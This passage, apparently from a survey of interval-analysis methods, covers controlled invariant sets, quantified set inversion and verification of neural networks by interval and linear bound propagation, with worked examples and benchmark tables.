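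The run also produces a controller. For each box in the final set, the program records the inputs that passed the test, and the controller looks up the box containing the current state and applies one of its recorded inputs. Li and Liu tested this on an inverted pendulum on a cart, where the pendulum had to stay within 0.05 radians of upright. The interval method took 1.9 seconds to find an invariant set of 156 boxes that covered 99.2% of the target region. A method that first replaces the model with a finite one on a uniform grid of width 0.001 took 41 seconds, used 1,881 cells and covered 2.8%. For a region around a tilted position, the interval method covered 99.1%, while the grid method found no invariant set even at half that width. Li and Liu attribute the grid method's failure to a cautious bound on how far nearby trajectories can separate, so a sharper bound might have helped. On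 a voltage converter with two switch positions, their Matlab program took 44 seconds. Two grid-based tools took 94 and 544 seconds, but a third, CoSyMA, took 8.

### Continuous inputs

Many machines have a continuous input, such as a force, rather than a few switch positions. One can still use Li and Liu's method by sampling the input, but a coarse sample may miss the values that work. Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, avoid sampling for models in which the input enters linearly:

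f(x, u) = f₀(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + gₘ(x)uₘ.

For each box of states, the program encloses the possible next states in a polytope. The functions gᵢ are nearly constant on a small box, so changing u mostly shifts this polytope. The program adds the remaining variation to the polytope as a margin, then finds every shift that puts the polytope inside the current set. Since this set is a union of boxes and may have gaps, the program first finds the shifts that put the polytope inside the set's convex hull, then removes those that make it overlap a gap. The remaining shifts correspond to a continuous range of safe inputs.

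As with Li and Liu's method, the result is guaranteed to be controlled invariant and to contain every set that is robust by a margin proportional to ε. Brown and colleagues compared the methods on the pendulum, with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 and ε = 0.001.

| Method | Time (s) | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu, 10 sampled inputs | 0.12 | 59.8% |
| Li and Liu, 1,000 sampled inputs | 0.59 | 97.9% |
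| Brown and colleagues | 0.54 | 97.9% |
| Brown and colleagues, removing failed boxes immediately | 0.63 | 97.9% |

Dense sampling is therefore just as good with one input. Brown and colleagues' method should have a greater advantage over sampling with several inputs, because 1,000 samples for each of two inputs make a million combinations, but they did not test such a case. Their method also has to subtract polytopes from one another to remove the gaps, and the best algorithms for this have exponential complexity.

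### Viability kernels

The viability kernel is the continuous-time counterpart of the largest controlled invariant set. For a set K of permitted states, it consists of all states from which some control keeps the system in K forever. The capture basin of a target T in K consists of all states from which some control brings the system to T in finite time without leaving K. If T lies in the viability kernel, so does its capture basin, since the system can go to T and then stay in K.

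Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, use this fact to work from the inside outwards. They start with a function V for which the region V(x) ≤ 0 is bounded and lies inside K. If at every point where V(x) = 0 some control makes V decrease, the system can always stay inside the region, so the region is viable.

For example, let x change at the rate x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and let K = [−2, 2]. With V(x) = x² − 1/4, the region is [−0.5, 0.5]. At x = 0.5, the control u = −1 gives a rate of −0.5, which points inwards, and u = 1 does the same at x = −0.5. From x = 0.9, the control u = −1 gives an initial rate of −0.1, and the system reaches 0.5 after about 1.6 time units. The capture basin contains every x strictly between −1 and 1. The viability kernel also includes −1 and 1, where the system can stand still but cannot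 reach [−0.5, 0.5]. Beyond these two points, no control prevents x from leaving K.

To enlarge the starting region, the program encloses the motion of whole boxes with guaranteed integration. It picks a control at random for each undecided box. If that control keeps the box in K and takes it into the region already known to be viable, the program adds the box to that region. If every possible control takes the box outside K or into the region already excluded, the program excludes the box. It bisects the remaining boxes. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin (2007) had already bracketed capture basins with intervals in *Inner and Outer Approximation of Capture Basin Using Interval Analysis*. Monnet and colleagues extended a later version of that work, which cut the entire undecided region into small boxes of equal size before testing them.

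Unlike the iteration that shrinks Ω, this procedure gives a valid inner approximation whenever it stops, because each new box leads to states already proved viable. But it needs a starting region, which Monnet and colleagues find by linearising the model around its equilibrium points and computing a quadratic Lyapunov function at each. In their example, a car with a weak engine must not fall off the cliffs at either end of a hilly landscape, and its speed must stay between −6 and 6. Finding elliptical viable regions around the tops and bottoms of the hills took 10 seconds. Enlarging them at a precision of 0.1 took another 1 hour and 23 minutes, a long time for only two state variables, and still left an undecided zone.

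Lyapunov functions can also help choose the controls. Qiu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization with Closed-loop DOA Enlargement*, use SIVIA to look for pairs of a state and a control for which a given Lyapunov function decreases and the next state again has a suitable control. Any controller that always picks such pairs brings the system to its equilibrium. Choosing from these pairs gives more freedom than tuning a formula with a few parameters, but SIVIA must pave the states and controls together, so each control adds a dimension.

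### Some control, every disturbance

A real system is also subject to disturbances. A state is then safe if a single control works for every disturbance, and the order of these two conditions matters. Suppose the next state is 2x + u + w, with a control u in [−0.5, 0.5] and a disturbance w in [−0.1, 0.1], and must be within 0.05 of zero.

- If the controller can measure the gust first, the condition is "for every w there is a u". It holds whenever |x| ≤ 0.225.
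- If it has to act first, the condition is "there is a u for every w". It never holds, because the gust alone moves the next state over a range of 0.2, while the target is only 0.1 wide.

Quantified set inversion brackets the set of x that satisfy a condition of this kind. Earlier algorithms, such as one that Pau Herrero and colleagues published in 2005, allowed only one change between "for all" and "there is". Goubault and colleagues allow any number of changes, and f can be the solution of a differential equation if one can bound its derivatives. Their controls are numbers or vectors rather than functions, so the method does not cover a control that reacts continuously to the disturbance.

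The two oracles that replace SIVIA's tests in their algorithm use bounds on derivatives. Let G be the target interval, and write the requirement f(x, p) ∈ G as f(x, p) − z = 0 for some z in G. Now define the effect of a variable as the slope of the left side in that variable times half the length of the variable's interval. If all the "for all" variables come before all the "there is" variables, the left side can certainly be made equal to any number in

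centre value ± (smallest total effect of the "there is" variables − largest total effect of the "for all" variables).

The requirement holds if the resulting interval contains 0, but the oracle proves nothing if the bracket is negative. To accept a whole box of x-values, the oracle treats x as another "for all" variable.

The running example requires z = p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to be in [−1/4, 1/4] for all p in [0, 1/4]. For the box [17/18, 19/18], the value of the expression at the centre (x = 1, p = 1/8) is 1/64, or about 0.016. The effect of z is 0.25, that of x is at most (253/108) × (1/18), or about 0.130, and that of p is at most 0.0625. Subtracting the effects of x and p from that of z leaves about 0.057. The resulting interval, 0.016 ± 0.057 or about [−0.042, 0.073], contains 0, so this is an inner box. One value of p is enough to reject the box [0, 1/2]. With p = 1/8, the centre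 value is 3.625 and the effect of x is at most 2.75, so the expression is at least 0.875 throughout the box, which is above the limit of 1/4.

### Which parameters one may subdivide

Smaller intervals give better bounds on the slopes, so it is tempting to cut the intervals of the parameters as well. Goubault and colleagues show with a simple statement why this needs care:

For all x in [−1, 1] there is y in [−1, 1] with x + y = 0.

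This is true, since y = −x always works. The rule above also proves it, because both effects are 1 and the interval is the number 0. But if y has to be in [−1, 0], the statement fails for x = −1, and if y has to be in [0, 1], it fails for x = 1. Neither half of y's interval works for every x, so a program that cuts only y would fail to prove this true statement.

Cutting x first solves this problem. For x in [−1, 0] one can use y in [0, 1], and for x in [0, 1] one can use y in [−1, 0]. This is valid because x comes first in the statement, so y may depend on it. The logic permits these subdivisions:

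| To prove that a box is | Parameter to cut | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| inside | any "there is" parameter | success on one piece |
| inside | a "for all" parameter with no "there is" before it | success on every piece |
| outside | any "for all" parameter | failure on one piece |
| outside | a "there is" parameter with no "for all" before it | failure on every piece |

A proof that a box is inside the solution set cannot split the range of a "for all" parameter that comes after a "there exists" parameter. For example, no single y satisfies |x + y| ≤ 0.5 for all x in [−1, 1]. But y = 0.5 works on [−1, 0] and y = −0.5 works on [0, 1], so splitting the range of x and checking each half separately would seem to prove that such a y exists.

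Goubault and colleagues also found a way to cut the ranges of all the parameters into pieces. To prove that a box is inside, they replace each "there is" parameter with a trial value, the midpoint of one of its pieces, which leaves only "for all" parameters that the program can cut freely. To prove that a box is outside, they fix the "for all" parameters and cut the others. The proofs are valid, but a fixed trial value cannot depend on another parameter. No single y satisfies x + y = 0 for every x, so this method cannot prove the statement above unless it is combined with other rules.

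### Experiments

Goubault and colleagues wrote an unoptimised prototype in the programming language Julia and ran it on a laptop processor. The next table shows how much of the search interval remained undecided in the running example, with the same tolerance for x and p.

| Tolerance | p not cut | One kind of parameter cut | Trial values, both kinds cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% (0.001 s) | 15.6% (0.002 s) | 12.5% (0.004 s) |
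| 0.01 | 7.0% (0.003 s) | 4.3% (0.027 s) | 1.2% (0.064 s) |
| 0.001 | 6.1% (0.021 s) | 3.0% (2.0 s) | 0.1% (1.0 s) |
| 0.0001 | 6.0% (0.158 s) | 3.0% (233 s) | 0.0% (31 s) |

If the program never cuts p, about 6% remains undecided however finely it cuts x. This is because the derivative bounds enclose p² in 1/64 ± 1/16 (about [−0.047, 0.078]), which is wider than the true range, [0, 0.0625]. In the middle column, the program cuts p only when it tries to reject a box, which removes about half of the undecided part.

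The goal in a harder example was to find all points in a square that stay at least 0.5 away from the hand of a moving three-segment robot arm. At a tolerance of 0.1, the basic algorithm left 93% of the square undecided. Cutting one kind of parameter reduced this to 52%, and the method with trial values reduced it to 9.2% in 5.3 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.01, the method with trial values left 0.8% undecided after almost five minutes.

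They also bracketed the positions that a vehicle with uncertain steering can reach at some time between 0 and 2 for every value of an adverse disturbance. The condition changes from "there is" to "for all" and back. The calculation took 2.6 milliseconds for the forward coordinate and 22 for the sideways one. The bracket was tight for the forward coordinate, with inner and outer intervals of [−0.96, 2.96] and [−1.01, 3.01]. For the sideways coordinate, they were [−0.99, 0.99] and [−1.94, 1.94], so the outer interval was almost twice as long as the inner one.

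Removing a quantifier by hand sometimes works much better than leaving it to the program. In another test, the program had to find all points in [−5, 5] × [−5, 5] that stay at least 0.5 away from an object moving around a circle of radius 2.5. It left 6.0% of the square undecided after 25 seconds, and 0.4% after 3,100 seconds. But a point is at least 0.5 from every position on the circle exactly when its distance from the centre is at most 2 or at least 3. This condition has no quantifier, and each variable occurs only once in the squared distance x₁² + x₂², so ordinary SIVIA can use exact ranges.

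## Paving the input region of a neural network

SIVIA needs only an inclusion function for f, so it also works when f is a trained neural network. A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a function called the activation to every component of the result. Each neuron produces one component of the layer's output. Common activations include the hyperbolic tangent, the logistic sigmoid, and ReLU, which returns max(0, z). For a classifier, the set to find may be all the inputs that the network assigns to one class.

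### Interval bound propagation

Passing a box through a network layer by layer gives an enclosure of the network's outputs on that box. If the box has midpoint c and half-widths r, the smallest box around all the values of Wx + b has midpoint Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) uses endpoints in the same way for other activations that never decrease. It also proves that the width of the final box is at most a constant times the width of the first. The inclusion function is therefore convergent, and the earlier sections' results on correctness, termination and convergence apply.

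This procedure, interval bound propagation, is the natural inclusion function of the network's formula. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) explains that if the resulting bounds leave only one possible class, every input in the box gets the same prediction. It is best to bound the differences between class scores instead of the scores themselves. For example, if the scores are h and h − 1, with h in [0, 5], their intervals [0, 5] and [−1, 4] overlap, although the first score is always 1 higher. Subtraction is linear, so one can build it into the last layer, where h cancels.

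Much of the work on network verification tries to prove a property over a single small box of inputs, such as all slight changes to one image. Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, motivates this by explaining that an attacker can mislead a good image classifier by altering some pixels. SIVIA repeats this kind of proof over a whole search region.

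A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows what happens. Let

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. Suppose we want all x in [0, 2] for which the output is at least 0.6. The exact answer is [0.6, 1.4].

| Interval for x | Propagated bounds | Exact range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | outer |
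| [0.75, 1] | [0.75, 1] | [0.75, 1] | inner |
| [1, 1.25] | [0.5, 1.25] | [0.75, 1] | undecided |
| [1, 1.125] | [0.75, 1.125] | [0.875, 1] | inner |
| [1.5, 1.75] | [0, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5] | undecided |
| [1.625, 1.75] | [0.125, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.375] | outer |

Below x = 1 the second neuron is off, so x reaches the output only through the first and the bounds are exact. Above 1, x reaches the output through both neurons, with slopes 1 and −2 that sum to a true slope of −1. The bounds treat the neurons as independent, so they are three times as wide as the input interval. Each bisection halves the excess width. At ε = 1/8, SIVIA accepts [0.625, 1.25] and leaves one boundary box at the left edge of the solution set and three at the right edge.

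### Why depth makes it worse

The wrapping effect builds up from layer to layer because interval propagation encloses each layer's outputs in a new upright box. Suppose one layer rotates the plane by 45° and the next rotates it back, with biases large enough to keep all the values positive, so that ReLU changes nothing. Together the two layers leave the size and shape of every set unchanged. But each rotation widens the propagated box by a factor of √2, so the box is twice as wide after one pair of layers and 1,024 times as wide after ten.

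If the slope of the activation never exceeds 1, a layer multiplies the width of the bounds by at most the largest row sum of |W|, and these factors multiply over the layers. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) defines the excess width as the width of the bounds minus the width of the exact range, and proves an upper limit for it.

Bisection still works, but it takes far more computation. If the bounds are 1,024 times too wide, the boxes must be about 1,024 times narrower to give an equally thin undecided layer. In two dimensions this takes about a million times as many boundary boxes, and each further input multiplies the number by another 1,024. *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning* (Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues) proposes both splitting and better enclosures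 of the activations for networks in medicine.

The weights, as well as the function, affect how loose the bounds are. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) recall a theorem that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network approximates it with interval bounds as close to the exact ranges as desired. They prove that the bounds can be exact for networks that compute with floating-point numbers.

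Over the real numbers, some looseness in the interval bounds is unavoidable. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around them whose bounds still contain that output. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is 1 at both −1 and 1. On [−0.5, 0.5], the bounds are [0, 1], which contain 1 even though |x| is at most 0.5 there.

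Training does not usually produce networks with tight bounds, and networks trained for provable robustness have been less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Hwang and colleagues report over 99% accuracy for ordinary networks and less than 63% for the best provably robust ones. They also point out that most theory assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real programs round after every operation. A proof about such a program has to account for its rounding errors.

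### Thrun's validity intervals

In the 1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proved statements about whole boxes of network inputs, in order to turn a network into rules of the form "if the input is in this box, the class is C". His method, validity-interval analysis, is a contractor in the sense of the earlier sections. It gives every neuron an interval that its output must lie in, then narrows the intervals by linear programming, forwards and backwards through the layers, without removing any combination of values that the network can produce.

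To prove a rule, Thrun adds the negation of its conclusion as a constraint. If an interval then becomes empty, no input in the rule's box belongs to the opposite class, and the rule holds. SIVIA with a contractor for the complement of the solution set proves in the same way that a box lies inside the solution set. Thrun also describes a search that starts with rules such as "everything is in C" and splits the box of any rule it cannot prove, much as SIVIA's loop does.

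For his experiment he used a different search, which starts from a random point and enlarges a box around it for as long as the proof succeeds. The network had five hidden neurons and modelled a robot arm with five joints, and the rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One rule covered 17.1% of all configurations with only two conditions, namely that the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. But coverage grew slowly:

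| Number of rules | Share of the input space covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

On average, the uncovered share fell by a factor of 1.65 each time the number of rules increased tenfold. This is close to the factor of 1.78 expected for small boxes along a surface in five dimensions, where the number of boxes grows with the fourth power of the precision. Thrun notes that no finite number of rules can cover the whole space, because the boundary between the classes is curved. He also considers his bounds too loose, because linear programming is applied to each layer of weights separately.

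### SIVIA on trained classifiers

Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015) applied SIVIA to trained networks in *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity through interval analysis*. The domain of validity for a class is the set of inputs for which the network's output for that class is close to 1, for example in [0.8, 1]. This set is the preimage of an interval, so SIVIA can bracket it directly.

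Adam, Likas and Vrahatis later used the volume of this domain to judge how well a network would classify new data. Nasiotis (2023) explains their simplest measure in *Accelerating SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis)*. This measure is the share of the input space covered by the domains of all classes, minus the share of known examples that the network gets wrong or leaves unclassified. The idea is that a new example is more likely to fall in a large domain than in a small one.

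But a large volume only means that the network is often confident. Nasiotis's test used spinal data from 310 patients, 210 of whom had abnormal findings. A network that classified every possible patient as abnormal with full confidence would cover the whole space and score 1 − 100/310, or about 0.68. Adam and coworkers also proposed a second measure, which accounts for where the known examples lie.

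Nasiotis timed the inversion on a network with six inputs, 30 hidden neurons and two outputs. He compared a sequential SIVIA program with one for graphics processors (GPUs) that cuts the search box into equal cells and tests them all in parallel. The GPU times are for half-precision numbers.

| ε | SIVIA, sequential | Grid, one A100 GPU | Grid, eight A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 minutes | 0.6 s | 2.1 s |
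| 0.06 | 15 hours | 36 s | 6.8 s |
| 0.03 | unfinished after 270 hours | 38 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The side of the smallest boxes halves from each row to the next. With six inputs, this should multiply the number of grid cells by 2⁶ = 64 and the number of SIVIA's boundary boxes by 2⁵ = 32. The measured times agree well with these factors. SIVIA's time rose by a factor of 31.6 between the first two rows, and the single GPU's by 56 and then 63. At this rate, the unfinished run would have taken about 20 days.

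The GPUs are much faster here, but the grid's advantage shrinks each time the boxes are halved. For two simple functions of two variables, Nasiotis found his GPU program slower than sequential SIVIA in most cases, mainly because of the time it took to copy the boxes back to main memory. Half precision keeps only about three decimal digits, so the results are proofs only if the program rounds every bound outwards.

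### One feature at a time

Adam and Likas (2023) consider a full inversion too computationally demanding at about ten inputs, so in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance and Explaining Neural Classifier* they vary one input and hold the others at their values in a particular example. SIVIA then works on an interval, where the number of boundary boxes usually stays the same as ε shrinks. They define the input's relevance as 1 minus the share of its range that keeps the output in the required interval.

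They tested this on Fisher's iris data, in which four measurements of a flower determine its species. The network had four inputs and two hidden neurons, the required output was [0.8, 1], and ε was 0.001. For one flower of the species *Iris versicolor*, the relevances were:

- petal length 0.695
- sepal length 0.249
- petal width 0.210
- sepal width 0

The network would therefore have recognised the flower with any sepal width in the range, but with only about 30% of the petal lengths. A second network, with eight hidden neurons, gave quite different relevances for the same flowers. The relevances reflect what a particular network has learned, which may not be what distinguishes the species.

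Each inversion has one variable, so Adam and Likas could also apply the method to a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, which recognised handwritten digits with 96.9% accuracy. They ran SIVIA once for each pixel of an image. The relevant pixels were mostly on the strokes and edges of the digit, though some were well away from it.

This method can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a network returns the larger of two inputs and both are 1. Changing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both have relevance 0, although nothing else affects the output.

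### Invariant sets for neural dynamics

A classifier is a network that one evaluates once. In control, a network can also predict the next state of a machine, and the question is then where the machine can stay safe forever. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, study models of the form

xₖ₊₁ = f₀(xₖ, uₖ) + N(xₖ, uₖ),

where x is the state, u is the control, f₀ is a known physical model and N is a network that corrects it. They pave the permitted region into three subpavings. The first is controlled invariant, the second lies outside the largest controlled invariant set, and the third is undecided.

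The inner part follows the iteration of Li and Liu, which repeatedly removes boxes that have no known control leading back into the current set. Ye and colleagues had to find a way to enclose the next states tightly when a network is part of the model, and a way to search through infinitely many controls.

For the first problem, they bound the next state by linear functions of the control. For a box of states and a range of controls, they compute numbers that satisfy

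a·u + c ≤ fᵢ(x, u) ≤ a′·u + c′

for each component fᵢ of the complete model. For f₀ they use a Taylor expansion about the midpoint, with a remainder from interval bounds on the second derivatives. For N they use linear bound propagation, which the next section explains. Both give linear functions of x and u, and replacing the part that depends on x with its smallest or largest value on the box leaves only u.

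For example, let f₀(x, u) = x + u + 0.1xu, with x in [0, 0.2] and u in [−1, 1]. At the midpoint, x = 0.1 and u = 0, f₀ is 0.1 and its slopes are 1 in x and 1.01 in u. The linear approximation at this point is off by at most 0.01, so the next state lies between 1.01u − 0.01 and 1.01u + 0.21. At u = 1 this gives [1, 1.22], which is exact. At u = −1 it gives [−1.02, −0.8], while the true range is [−1, −0.82]. The bounds loosen as the range of controls grows, so Ye and colleagues can split the range and bound each slice separately.

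### A finite choice of controls

The enclosure of the next states is now a box whose faces move linearly as u changes. The current set is a union of boxes, so it can start or stop containing the enclosure only when a face of the enclosure crosses a coordinate where one of these boxes begins or ends. Each crossing occurs at a point on the control axis if there is one control, along a line if there are two, and on a hyperplane in general. These divide the control space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the set contains the enclosure either for every u or for none, so it is enough to test one value of u per region.

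Suppose that there is one state variable, the current set is [0, 1] ∪ [2, 4], and the enclosure is [u, u + 0.5] with u between 0 and 3. A face passes an endpoint of the set at u = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which leaves five regions:

| Region of controls | Control tested | Enclosure | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.75] | yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | [0.75, 1.25] | no |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 | [1.25, 1.75] | no |
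| 1.5 to 2 | 1.75 | [1.75, 2.25] | no |
| 2 to 3 | 2.5 | [2.5, 3] | yes |

Five tests thus determine whether each control works, including those in the gap in the set, which Brown and colleagues had to handle by subtracting polytopes. The program tests only full regions, so it can miss a control that works at a single isolated point, where the enclosure fits exactly. The resulting set may therefore be smaller, but it is still correct.

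If no control works, the program bisects the box, and it discards boxes that still fail at width ε. A separate iteration builds up the outside part. It excludes a box if, for every slice of controls, all the possible next states are outside the permitted region or in the part already excluded.

Ye and colleagues prove that both iterations end and that their results are correct for any ε and any number of slices. They also prove that if some control takes a state into the interior of the current set, every small enough box around that state passes the test. They leave the size of the remaining error to future work.

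The tests are independent, so the program groups pairs of a state box and a control slice into batches, and a GPU does the matrix multiplications for a whole batch at once. Unlike Nasiotis's program, this one keeps the adaptive bisection and does not subdivide regions that a large box has already classified.

### Lane keeping and turbulence

The first example is a 2-metre-wide car that must stay in a 3.5-metre lane at 6 metres per second. The two state variables are the sideways displacement and a combination of displacement and heading, each limited to the range −0.75 to 0.75, and the control is the steering angle. The whole model is a ReLU network with hidden layers of eight and four neurons, trained to imitate standard equations for a car. Ye and colleagues used three control slices and a desktop computer with an RTX 5070 Ti GPU. The times are for the inner set only.

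| Cells per side | Steering up to 5° | Steering up to 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 s | 0.22 s |
| 64 | 0.56 s | 0.34 s |
| 128 | 0.91 s | 0.31 s |
| 256 | 1.14 s | 0.36 s |
| 512 | 1.49 s | 0.51 s |
| 1,024 | 3.81 s | 0.86 s |

A full grid would have 1,024 times as many cells in the last row as in the first, but the run times rose only about 11-fold and 4-fold. The undecided region shrank as the cells became smaller. The program ran faster on the wider steering range, probably because more boxes passed the test before it had to cut them.

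The example comes from a 2025 method by Li, Wei and coworkers, which uses mixed-integer linear programming. According to Ye and colleagues, that method works only for piecewise-linear activation functions and scales poorly to larger networks. They do not compare its running time with that of their own method.

The guarantee applies to the network, not to the car. On test data the network's mean squared error was 5.06 × 10⁻⁷, so a typical error is about 0.0007, or half the side of the smallest cells. The largest error may be much greater, and the invariant set would need a safety margin to cover it. Ye and colleagues name robustness to such uncertainty as a next step.

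In the second example, a point moves through a fixed, turbulent two-dimensional flow and must stay in a square of side 2π. It can add a velocity of up to 0.5 in each direction. The network for the flow is much larger, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and hyperbolic tangent activations. Computing the inner set took 79.5 seconds with 1,024 cells per side, 245.1 seconds with 2,048 and 2,056.3 seconds with 4,096.

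These times grow faster than the number of cells along an edge, which doubles from one resolution to the next. One likely reason is the search for controls. In one time step, the controls can shift the enclosure by a total of 0.02 in each direction. Over that distance, a face of the enclosure can cross up to 4, 7 and 14 cell edges at the three resolutions, which gives at most 81, 225 and 841 control regions for each box. The iteration may also need more rounds.

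Both examples have only two state variables. Each additional state variable adds a dimension to bisect, while a larger network only makes each test slower and may loosen the bounds. With 1,024 cells per side, the edge of the invariant set passes through roughly a thousand cells in two dimensions, a billion in four and a million billion in six. A lane-keeping model that also tracked the car's speed and its position along the road would have four state variables.

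## Preimage approximation with linear bounds

Interval bound propagation keeps only the range of each neuron's value and loses how that value depends on the input. Linear bound propagation keeps a formula instead. For a given box of inputs, it computes two linear functions that enclose the network's output:

Ax + b ≤ f(x) ≤ A′x + b′ for every x in the box.

These bounds can certify part of a box, which SIVIA's tests cannot do. If the requirement is f(x) ≥ 0, every x in the box with Ax + b ≥ 0 satisfies it. These inputs form a polytope, the part of the box on one side of a slanted hyperplane.

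### From a neuron to a half-space

Only the activations need approximating, since the rest of the network is linear. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies in [l, u] for all x in the box.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and returns z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and returns 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1.

To bound the output from below, the program starts at the last layer and works backward. It replaces each unstable neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Then it multiplies out the weights to express the bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until only the inputs are left. l and u come from an earlier pass of the same kind or from interval bounds.

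In linear propagation, stable neurons cause no error, and terms in the same variable cancel. In the previous section, interval bounds for ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) on [1, 1.25] were three times too wide. Both neurons are active there, so linear propagation gives 2 − x, which is exact. Linear propagation is also exact for the layers that rotate the plane back and forth, while ten pairs of those layers widened the interval bounds by a factor of 1,024.

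If several linear inequalities define the output set Y, the program bounds the left side of each one separately. Each lower bound gives a half-space, and every input in the box that lies in all of these half-spaces is certified. The upper bounds give a polytope that contains all of the preimage in the box. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) bases an algorithm for inner approximations on this step, and *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to outer ones. In one of their examples, a network classifies points of the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] by quarter. Before any split, the outer polytope for the quarter [0, 1] × [0, 1] extends to about 1.24 in x₁ and 1.18 in x₂.

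### Two neurons on the unit square

Let f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) on the unit square, with the requirement f(x) ≥ 0. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, f(x) = x₁ − x₂, and the exact preimage is the triangle where x₁ ≥ x₂. But a program that approximates each neuron separately cannot use this identity.

Write d for x₁ − x₂, which ranges over [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable. The first is at least αd and the second is at most (1 − d)/2, so

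f(x) ≥ αd − (1 − d)/2 = (α + 1/2)d − 1/2.

The best choice is α = 1, which certifies every input with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/3. These inputs form a triangle with an area of 2/9, or 44% of the preimage. The upper bound is 3(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2, so the preimage contains no input with x₁ − x₂ < −1/3. SIVIA's interval test shows only that f lies in [−1, 1], which leaves the whole square undecided.

If we divide the square into N × N equal boxes, the interval test accepts every box below the diagonal and none on it, so it certifies a fraction 1 − 1/N of the preimage. Linear bounds also certify 4/9 of the preimage in each diagonal box, which raises the fraction to 1 − 5/(9N).

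| Boxes per side | Whole boxes only | Polytopes from linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.4% |

Neither method ever becomes exact here. Linear bounds improve the result only modestly because both neurons change sign exactly on the edge of the preimage, so both are unstable in every box on the diagonal. When the edge crosses a box where all neurons are stable, the polytope is exact, while whole boxes still approximate the edge with a staircase.

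Splitting on one activation solves the problem. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and the second, whose input is x₂ − x₁, is inactive. The bound then equals d, which certifies that the whole piece is in the preimage. Where x₁ − x₂ < 0, f is negative, so none of that piece is in the preimage.

This requires the program to use the new inequality when it bounds the second neuron. If it only makes the first neuron linear, the lower bound on the active piece is still 3d/2 − 1/2, so the split does not help. Splitting on the second neuron as well would then give the exact answer.

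### What an exact preimage costs

A ReLU network is linear on each piece of the input space where the sign of every unstable neuron is fixed. If Y is a polytope, the preimage is therefore a union of polytopes, and one can compute it exactly by going through all the pieces. The number of pieces depends on how many neurons and inputs there are. With two inputs, a hidden layer of 20 neurons divides the plane by 20 lines into at most 211 pieces. With 20 or more inputs, the same layer can make 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million.

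Zhang and colleagues timed an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on small networks. On average, it took 53 minutes and found 13 polytopes for the network with four quarters, which has 20 hidden neurons. For nine aircraft collision avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each, it averaged 106 minutes and 131 polytopes. The method could not handle the larger networks in their other tests.

Better programming cannot remove this difficulty in general. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cites a proof by Marzari and coworkers that measuring a preimage's share of the input space is #P-complete. It is therefore as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is believed to be much harder than finding one.

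### PREMAP

PREMAP therefore splits only where it expects a large improvement. For an inner approximation, it works as follows:

1. Compute a polytope of certified inputs for the whole search box.
2. Take the subregion where the polytope misses the largest estimated volume of the preimage.
3. Cut this subregion in two, either on an input or on the sign of a neuron's input.
4. Compute a new polytope for each part, adjusting the slopes α to enlarge it.
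5. Stop if the estimated total volume has reached a target or the number of rounds has reached a limit. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For an outer approximation, the program uses upper bounds and tries to reduce the excess volume. It can stop at any time with a valid result.

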